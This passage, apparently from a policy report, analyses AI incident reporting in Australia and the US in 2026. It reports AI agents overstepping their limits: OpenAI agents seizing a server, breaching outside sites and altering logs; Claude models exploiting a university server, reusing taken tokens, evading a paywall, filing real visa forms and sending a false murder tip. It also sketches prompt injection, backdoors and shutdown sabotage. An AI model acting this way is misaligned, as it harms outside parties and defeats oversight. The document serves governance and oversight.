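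The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry in writing that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then OpenAI had written to the government, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security knew of the breach, and the prime minister had ordered a review, but none of this counted as a report to the police. Hugging Face, by contrast, had gone to law enforcement before it knew who had attacked it.

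A formal report might not have led to charges. According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law, and OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional. Hacking offences typically require that someone meant to gain access without permission, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did. Burke wants to close that gap, arguing that nobody should be able to claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But even without charges, a police investigation could have independently established what OpenAI knew in August and why it waited. Instead, the public has had to rely on OpenAI's account and on a government review whose findings remain secret.

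### Eighteen recommendations

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran that review with other agencies, including the Signals Directorate, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them.

News reports disagreed about whether Australia had committed to mandatory reporting. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, which carries Reuters' first version of the story, said Australia would make companies report immediately when their models go rogue. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying the Guardian, said the government would consider it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the published review set no reporting rule or start date.

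The text of recommendation 3 supports the more cautious reports. As quoted by Bot Mutiny, it is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so a government that accepts it has agreed only to consider the idea. The confusion arose because Albanese went further in person. He told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting" for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and said that mandatory protections would form part of a bill planned for 2027. His statements are a political commitment to legislate, but they did not create a legal duty to report, so after 10 November a company in OpenAI's position could still choose whether to tell Australia.

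If parliament enacts recommendation 3, the trigger for disclosure could be much broader than California's. The recommendation covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, and it doesn't require death, injury or financial loss. The takeover of OpenAI's internal server on 5 July would very likely qualify, but many trivial incidents might too, unless the law defines misaligned behaviour more narrowly.

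Recommendation 4 is that officials explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protection for developers and others who disclose them. Its model is Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information a company gives them about a cyber incident. HeadTopics says companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

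Recommendation 8, by contrast, asks the Attorney-General's Department, the police and other agencies to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules. It also suggests a new offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Guardian that those in charge of AI companies needed to be criminally liable because fines hardly hurt such wealthy companies. He has a point about fines, but a manager who fears prosecution may hesitate to put an embarrassing near miss in writing. Legislators could limit this conflict by protecting the contents of reports made promptly, while still allowing prosecutors to prove the conduct from other evidence.

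The government is also considering six obligations for AI companies, including rapid notification, security controls throughout development, independent evaluation of models and published safety frameworks. Security controls during development might have prevented both incidents, since the agents involved were prototypes or were running with reduced safeguards. A new regulator would enforce the rules. Albanese said it would have significant penalties and independent evaluations of models at its disposal, but he did not describe a power to order a halt. He did not answer directly when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

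A reporting rule would have to specify a recipient, or another company could comply by writing to the same inbox OpenAI used. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would require a proper way to notify the government, although how soon companies would have to report remained unclear. The package also includes guidance for agencies on how to escalate incidents. Without that guidance, even a strict deadline for OpenAI would not have prevented the five-day delay before its email reached the cyber security agency.

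## Anthropic's reports of October 2026 and the White House demand for immediate notice

On 9 October 2026, while Australian officials were still reviewing the Medicare breach, Anthropic published a report on unintended things its Claude models had done to outside websites. The same day, a White House task force declared that AI companies had to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. A week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defined some of these incidents.

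### What Anthropic found

In July, Anthropic had begun to review transcripts of its models' test runs. According to its report, as quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), reviewers started with hacking tests, in which the models were not supposed to have internet access, and then moved on to tests that deliberately allowed it. They looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins Anthropic had disclosed over the summer and found none, so they widened the search to milder ones.

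Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of these cases. One model was working on a scientific analysis when a university's public tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in the university's server, ran its own commands there and finished the calculation. Another model took working access tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server directly. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

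The visa applications came from a test in which an unreleased research model had to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form on the agency's website. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* adds that this happened several times in the same evaluation. Anthropic didn't name the agency, but according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), a State Department official said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 applications for non-immigrant visas in August and one in May. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the two accounts as describing the same episode, which seems right. The applications were incomplete, the department processed none of them, and it said its systems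 were not compromised.

The false tip came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank. The site's filter marked the message as spam, so it never reached investigators.

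| Event | Date in 2026 | Anthropic discovers it | Anthropic tells the affected body | Time from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | At least 130 days |
| 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 38 to 68 days |
| False homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |

(PJ Media dates the 19 applications to August 2025, but other accounts give 2026.)

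The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The delay was 81 days, closer to three months and almost as long as the 84 days OpenAI took to tell Australia. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72 days and took the other nine to prepare its report. The Japanese trade site ITmedia, in *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, reports that Anthropic finished a technical review before notifying the police, and dates the notice to 8 October. Company representatives met police officials that day, which may explain the discrepancy in dates.

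Neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour one would have applied, because a false tip that hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident under California's law, and New York's definitions are likely to be similar. Nine days would have met California's deadline and missed New York's by six days if they had applied. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those nine days looking for a person who did not exist. Anthropic could have phoned them on 28 September and sent the technical details later.

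### "Not optional"

President Trump had created the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, five days before it made its demand. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, he announced the force in a social media post on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

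On 9 October, the force announced that Anthropic had contacted it earlier that day about the "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", as quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. It said companies had to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a recurrence. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the force added. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that the force also warned it would not tolerate late notice, inadequate repairs or attempts to avoid responsibility.

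The force described reporting as a national security obligation, but no published account names a law that created that obligation. Trump had assigned the force to coordinate policy and make recommendations. On 17 October, eight days after the statement, MeriTalk reported that the force was "considering mandatory reporting requirements", so the companies were probably not yet legally required to report.

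The statement specified no penalties. Kupor has said that the force will work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to apply existing criminal and civil laws. But The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI safety* notes that legal experts doubt how well these laws fit, since legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Such laws might punish a company for harm its model caused, but not necessarily for failing to disclose a harmless incident.

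Companies had to tell the affected parties and cooperate with the authorities, but the force published no form, contact point or list of what a report should contain. A presentation at a workshop in May had defined incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body about a qualifying event. NIST, the federal agency that sets technical standards, published it as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The October statement did not designate a body to receive reports or define which events qualified.

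A deadline of "immediately" could run from the event, from its discovery, or from the moment the company understands what happened. Anthropic's notice to Philadelphia would have been 81 days late counting from the event and nine days late counting from its discovery. It may have been on time if the deadline ran only from the end of Anthropic's technical review.

### The accord signed ten days earlier

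Clayton told an interviewer that the government was building on the White House accord of 29 September, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had signed. Anthropic had discovered the false tip the day before the signing, though there is no evidence that anyone at the meeting knew about it.

The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including their own evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by the board of directors. They also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. News accounts mention no promise to report incidents to the government or to victims.

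The two documents could complement each other, because the force wants companies to report what they find, and an outside auditor might find an incident that a company has missed or hidden. Kupor sketched such an arrangement in a television interview on 12 October, suggesting that auditors could report to corporate boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance and pursue enforcement. According to MeriTalk, he said the government would not simply take the companies' word that they had done their work.

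### What exists by December

Around 15 October, at its first formal meeting, the force assigned Michael to design a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Until then, each company had to work out which office to call. Michael is a Pentagon official, but neither the State Department's visa site nor the Philadelphia police falls under the Pentagon.

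The force has 120 days from its creation, until about 1 February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations. As of early December, there is no public sign that Michael's process is operating or that the force has set a deadline or a penalty.

In early November, NIST published a report on the May workshop, attended by more than 400 people. Participants wanted incident reports to follow common formats and contracts to require AI suppliers to notify their customers, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST plans to update its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents to also cover AI systems that malfunction or take unintended actions. This work may eventually produce the definitions and forms that the October demand lacked, but NIST's guidance alone would not require companies to report.

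### The guidance of 16 October

NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review describes them in detail. The agencies begin by distinguishing ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target, from the events of 2026, which they treat as "control incidents", in which the AI system is the source of the trouble.

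A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant, "uninstructed" actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of an incident, but where an incident was imminent or could reasonably have been foreseen.

The definition does not require harm, and Hoefer points out that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. This makes the definition much broader than California's. It would very likely cover the incident in early July when OpenAI agents seized control of an internal server, before they reached Hugging Face.

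An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide text on a web page telling any visiting agent to email its files to a certain address. If an agent obeys, the agencies treat its action as instructed, so the action is not the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model that someone has secretly built to misbehave when it receives a signal.

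The exclusion separates two problems that need different fixes. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions needs better protection against such attacks, while one that strays from its task on its own may need different training or tighter containment. Reporting both together would make it harder to see how often agents stray on their own. But the owner of the stolen files needs a warning in either case, and a developer may need days to find out whether hidden instructions were responsible. Ordinary cybersecurity rules can still require an injection attack to be reported.

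The agencies ask developers to keep enough evidence to reconstruct what an agent did, including the model's weights and earlier saved versions, network logs, the agent's recorded reasoning and the actions that safeguards rejected. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant, since agents may try to alter them, as OpenAI's did. People should verify the main facts, and developers should also check them with models from a different family than the one involved in the incident.

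The guidance then sets out whom to tell:

- Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' own response teams.
- They should make any report the law already requires, including to CISA and the police.
- After that, they are invited to send voluntary reports of incidents and near-misses to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and to CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tested Fable 5 under its older name, CAISI. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why.

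Developers should also not restart a system until they have verified that their containment works, for example by replaying the incident against the new controls. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, its agents reached the internet again within a day. Under the guidance, the developer's leadership still decides whether to restart.

### Were the visa applications and the tip control incidents?

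The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident well. Anthropic had told the model to fill out a practice form, so submitting a real one was uninstructed and went outside the limits of the task. There is no sign that an attacker prompted it. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised communication with outside parties. The main doubt is whether the action was significant, because the department processed nothing. Twenty filings on a live government system over several months seem significant enough, and Hoefer also thinks the episode closely resembles a control incident.

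The police tip is a harder case because Anthropic's instructions were loose. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's explanation that the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic could argue that the model did as it was told, which was to perform example tasks on web pages, and that the instructions were at fault.

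However, the definition also covers implicit policies. No sensible operator would want a test model to invent evidence about a murder and send it to the police, and a false lead could reasonably count as destructive. This reading seems the better one, and it makes the tip a control incident if the tip was significant. Anthropic judged from the transcript that the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That affects how worrying the behaviour is, but the definition does not require an intent to deceive.

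The spam filter doesn't make the tip a near-miss either. A control incident depends on what the agent did, not on whether harm followed, and the model had already submitted the message when the filter kept it from detectives. In ordinary usage, a near-miss is harm narrowly avoided, so the tip would count as one. A company could easily choose that milder label, and because the guidance is voluntary, no official has to rule on the choice.

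### Can an informal demand work?

One argument is that frontier developers have good reason to report incidents even if no statute requires it, because they need the government's goodwill. In June, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's best models off the market in an evening, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials had threatened the company with export controls even before that. By October, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It warned investors in its filing that government bodies might selectively target it, possibly through investigations, licensing restrictions and visa measures against its staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*.

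An informal demand is also quick and flexible. The force made its demand on the day it heard from Anthropic, while Australia does not expect to legislate until 2027. The force could also apply the demand to conduct below California's threshold.

There is little evidence so far that the demand has produced reports. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October, before the force issued its statement. The same seems true of a later disclosure, described in The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State's Voter Data*. Claude got around a paywall in Georgia to collect aggregate vote counts, but did not retrieve individual voters' records. Anthropic confirmed this to Axios in late October, about three weeks after telling the state and the White House. Fear of the government may have encouraged these reports, but the demand of 9 October probably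 did not prompt them.

The Georgia case also shows that the White House has limited influence over others who receive notice of an incident. Federal officials urged the Georgia secretary of state's office to make the incident public, but a source told Axios that the office did not. Anthropic's report of 9 October had mentioned a model that used a token to query a state agency's database without paying. If this was the same incident, the public had known its outline for two weeks without knowing that it concerned election data.

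The opposing argument is that without a rule, nobody can rely on a duty to notify or contest it. The Philadelphia police cannot count on the next developer to call them, especially if it is a small company that sells nothing to the government and has no share offering to protect. When Anthropic did not fully answer an informal request from members of Congress, they could only ask again. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained that Anthropic's reply to their letter of 10 August had not addressed whether anyone noticed unusual activity before 23 July in the test environments behind its earlier break-ins.

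Anthropic's warning to investors supports the case for informal pressure, but it also shows the risk to companies. If officials punished Anthropic for a nine-day delay and overlooked a longer one at a company they liked better, Anthropic could not defend itself by pointing to a deadline it had met. When Commerce imposed its licence requirement in June, an Anthropic customer could challenge the order in court, but the October statement attached no penalty that a judge could review. Companies may also report less candidly if they are unsure what officials will do with the information.

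The informal demand is therefore most useful as a stopgap for a few large companies that already talk to the White House. Even for them, it applies only to incidents they have discovered. An expert cited by Mint suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed. As with the Australian breach, a stricter deadline could have shortened only the time after discovery, which was nine of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic has since decided to cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work.

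## Federal proposals in the United States, from reporting to licensing

When the White House demanded immediate notice in October 2026, it had no law to back the demand, although the federal government had begun creating a legal duty to report three years earlier. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, describe how they protected its weights, and share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter of any such training under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days.

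The rule would have given officials regular information about the industry, but it would have been a poor way to warn them of urgent dangers. A company that discovered a dangerous capability just after filing could have waited until the next quarter to report it. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal went no further.

Four bills now before Congress, three in the House and one in the Senate, would create new duties. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would provide for emergency shutdown orders. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat,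 combines incident reports, audits and emergency orders. The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make participation in a federal evaluation programme a condition of release. OpenAI has also published its own framework, which Khan (2026) examined clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

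Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 22 March 2027. On 1 March its own tests show that the model can break into the control systems of a power grid and shut them down. Suppose also that Congress has enacted each proposal in the table and that officials have written the necessary rules. The developer can always hold the model back, and officials may have powers under other laws, but the table leaves out both.

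| Proposal | Who hears of the finding before release | Who may stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce, by 8 March; congressional leaders within another 48 hours if the risk is imminent | Nobody |
| OpenAI's framework | The government's evaluators, if their own tests reveal the skill in time | Nobody |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | Nobody, until an incident has occurred |
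| FRONTIER Act | The developer's auditor, if it asks; then the commerce secretary, if the auditor judges the risk imminent | The commerce secretary |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department, if it asks or its own tests reveal the skill | The law itself, but only if the developer has not cooperated |

### Seven days to tell Commerce

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers incidents and, unlike California's law, dangerous capabilities. A developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a model could materially speed up attacks on critical infrastructure in a way that might seriously endanger the public. The grid finding clearly meets this threshold. Similar clauses cover help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and evidence that a model can automate AI research. The bill excludes some behaviour that developers deliberately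 provoke in tests, but only attempts to escape human control, so the exclusion doesn't affect hacking skill.

Commerce would therefore receive the report by 8 March, two weeks before release. It could share the report with other agencies, which could warn electricity companies, but it could not block the release. The bill lets the secretary issue orders, subpoena witnesses and require corrective action only to enforce the reporting duty. A developer that hid the finding could be fined up to $2 million a day. If it reported the finding, it would comply fully with the bill even if it then released the model.

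Congress might learn of incidents later than summaries of the bill suggest. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a 48-hour deadline for Commerce to pass on the most serious incidents. In the bill's text, that deadline applies only to reports that present "an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm". The recipients are the four party leaders and the chairs of six committees. Commerce might reasonably decide that a skill in an unreleased model is not yet an imminent risk. A separate 30-day deadline seems meant to cover everything else, but as drafted it refers to developers' follow-up reports, not their first ones. This looks like a drafting error that legislators could easily fix. Even then, 30 days from 8 March is 7 April, more than two weeks after the release.

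The bill gives developers strong protection for what they report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to "regulate" that company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. But agencies could still use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to the public. If Commerce answered the grid report with an export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, the developer would complain that the department was using the developer's own report to regulate it, and the department would reply that it was preventing a risk. The text offers some support for both arguments, and a developer's lawyers would want the question settled before they advised the company to report candidly.

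Moran says he wants the government to have "the information needed to act quickly", but any order to halt a model would have to come from another law. His bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers. Khan's comments on reporting in general suggest this could take longer, because four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the bill is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that, as of July, it had no sponsor besides Moran.

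### An evaluation that cannot block a release

OpenAI published its framework on 2 June 2026. It would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

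In the grid case, CAISI's evaluators might find the skill themselves, since the framework has them test for dangerous capabilities. The developer would not have to file a separate incident report with them, because that requirement covers only deployed models. If CAISI confirmed the danger on 15 March, the developer could still release the model on 22 March, provided it disclosed the finding. If the deadline passed on 20 March with the tests half done, the developer could release the model with no finding to disclose.

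OpenAI argues that a strong system needs several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts that there is legitimate value in not placing one government censor between a company and its customers. But she objects that in the worst cases, such as a city losing power, the developer that ignored a warning would face bad publicity and perhaps liability, which would not undo the harm. She also notes that the deadline weakens the system most when CAISI is busiest, since several releases in the same month could easily overwhelm its small staff.

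Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. This would be an improvement in the grid case, where an extra month could let electricity companies repair the flaws the model exploits, though it would not give CAISI a veto. She points to a more demanding proposal, which Anthropic published eight days after OpenAI's. It is modelled on aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

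### Shutdown orders after an incident

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and to operators that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such a system to others. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

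They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. The term covers a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It also covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Once the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, ten times the fine for other violations.

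None of this would help in March, because a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The grid finding would therefore trigger neither a report nor an order. If a customer blacked out a city in April, the department could act within hours to limit the disaster, provided the damage was large enough or the model had gone out of control.

The testing exclusion also makes it unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was arguably no longer controlled once agents had left it. But OpenAI could still have relied on the phrase "other structured testing," which the bill leaves undefined. An amendment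 making the exclusion inapplicable to any effect on outside systems would remove the doubt.

Supporters say a guaranteed off switch would help the industry. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers their competitors can't. The main practical objection is that hospitals or utilities may depend on the system that an official turns off. Under the bill, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

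### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and emergency orders

Obernolte and Trahan's bill starts from California's four kinds of incident but removes the words "death or bodily injury". Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds now require no harm, and that the deadline fell from 15 days in a June draft to 72 hours. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had much less reason to doubt that the Hugging Face breach was reportable. But a test result still does not count as an incident, so the developer in the grid case would not have to file an incident report.

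The Commerce Department would rely on auditors instead. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and whether the company followed its own policy. It would report to the department and the company at least every six months. If a new capability invalidated a favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to file a supplemental report.

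Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would "recommend" corrective actions, but their findings would not bind the company. After a regular audit, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the auditor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The company must send Commerce that opinion within 30 days of receiving the audit. Skipping a step could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill contains no penalty for a company that responds on time and rejects the advice.

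This is weaker than the sponsors had led people to expect. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quoted no binding language in the draft but reported a Trahan aide's assurance that the introduced bill would make companies do exactly what the auditor considered necessary. The July text does not require this. One clause requires Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". It appears among the rules for auditors, so it probably concerns their conduct, but a determined under secretary might try to use it to make some recommendations compulsory.

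The bill's real power lies in its section on emergency orders. If an auditor determines that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. In the grid case, the sequence might run as follows:

1. On 5 March the auditor learns of the test and concludes that releasing the model would pose an imminent catastrophic risk.
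2. By 8 March it refers the matter to the secretary.
3. The secretary hears the developer, or explains in writing why there is no time to, and serves a provisional order. The order takes effect at once and can last up to 45 days.
4. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order. Courts cannot review a provisional order except on constitutional grounds.
5. The secretary can follow it with a final order lasting 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding and open to challenge in a federal court in Washington.

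Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Each order would have to state the facts behind it and the conditions for lifting it, information that Anthropic did not get in June.

Without the emergency route, the audit would be too slow. If the auditor filed a supplemental report on 12 March, the developer's formal response to Commerce would not be due until 2 April, 11 days after the release.

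The sequence also depends on the auditor learning of the test. The bill requires a developer to give its auditor access on request but does not expressly require it to volunteer a bad result. A smaller frontier developer would have no licensed auditor. Commerce might then learn of the danger from a whistleblower, or from the developer's public risk report, which could appear on the day of release.

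The other limit is the size of the danger, for which the bill keeps California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Shutting down a large grid could plausibly reach it. The LessWrong commentary criticizes the bill because under it "we can see a lot, but still only act on large events". That is a fair description, though a secretary who could halt models over small events would also have more opportunities to misuse that power.

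The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own process. Another export-control hold like the one in June would be unenforceable if it rested on that ground. Officials could still try such a hold by claiming a lesser danger, and the bill's hearings and deadlines would not apply.

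In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte presents the bill as protection from catastrophe with "clear rules of the road" for developers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry object to the auditing and data-sharing duties in the June draft. The July bill is also weak on funding. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but the July bill creates the under secretary's office without a comparable sum. An office that cannot afford experts will struggle to justify an order at a hearing.

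### Evaluation as a condition of release

The bill from Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, comes closest to licensing. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Releasing a model without complying would be illegal, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

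The bill prohibits a developer from releasing a model, even a harmless one, unless the developer has joined the department's programme and answered its requests. It sets no standard that a model must pass, and it gives the department no express power to refuse a release because of test results. A developer that had met both conditions could release the grid-attacking model on 22 March, even if the department's own testers had confirmed the danger.

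Officials might still gain time. If the Energy Department asked for the weights on 15 March, the developer could not lawfully release the model until it had supplied them. The department is also a sensible recipient in this case, since it already works with electricity companies on cybersecurity and could help them prepare. But this delay is a poor substitute for the power to block a release, because it ends once the developer supplies the weights.

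The senators intended the programme to gather evidence for a permanent system of federal oversight, which Congress would have to create separately. Opponents of licensing object to that aim. Sacks's complaint that fixed costs favour large laboratories also applies here, though the computing threshold would exempt most start-ups. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 and has not become law.

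### Overriding state laws

The dispute most likely to decide the FRONTIER Act's fate is over preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The sponsors evidently did not intend the word "new" to exempt laws already in force.

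Congress has fought before over whether to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, warning that the industry would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court.

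The industry argues that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of state rules. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's own economist assumed. Anton Leicht, cited in Transformer, makes a better argument from the safety side. He thinks a federal law would start building the institutions needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a stronger bill would lose time.

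The strongest objection to preemption is its timing. Khan warned that OpenAI's framework, which also includes preemption, could remove working state laws years before federal evaluators were ready. The FRONTIER Act has the same flaw on a smaller scale. Its ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and the licensed audits would start even later. For up to six months, developers might not have to report incidents to any government office.

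The July text would also affect California's newest proposals unevenly. It would block wider state reporting, and its section on audits would block any state requirement for approval before release. California might still be able to enact its proposed stop orders, though courts would probably have to decide, because a state power to halt a dangerous model does not obviously count as transparency, auditing or reporting.

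Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline under which the bill would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. The federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one, while Illinois might keep stricter audit rules. She has not yet published the full text. The change may reduce industry support for the bill, since companies would still have to check each state for stricter rules.

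### Prospects in December 2026

Congress has enacted none of the four bills. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

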